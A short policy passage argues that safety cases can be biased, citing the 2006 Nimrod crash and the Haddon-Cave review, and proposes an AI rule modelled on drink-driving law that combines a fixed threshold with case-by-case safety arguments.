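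The weakness of a safety case is that someone who already believes a system is safe can write a persuasive one. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after a safety case had failed to identify the danger properly. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI companies have much less experience to draw on and stronger commercial reasons to conclude that their systems are safe.

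American drink-driving law combines a fixed line with case-by-case judgement. A driver over the limit is guilty without further proof of impairment, but prosecutors can still charge a driver under the limit if they can show that alcohol affected the driver's driving. An AI rule could work similarly. Developers would have to apply the safeguards to any model above the cutoff, whatever they argued, and would still have to make a convincing case that a model below it was safe.
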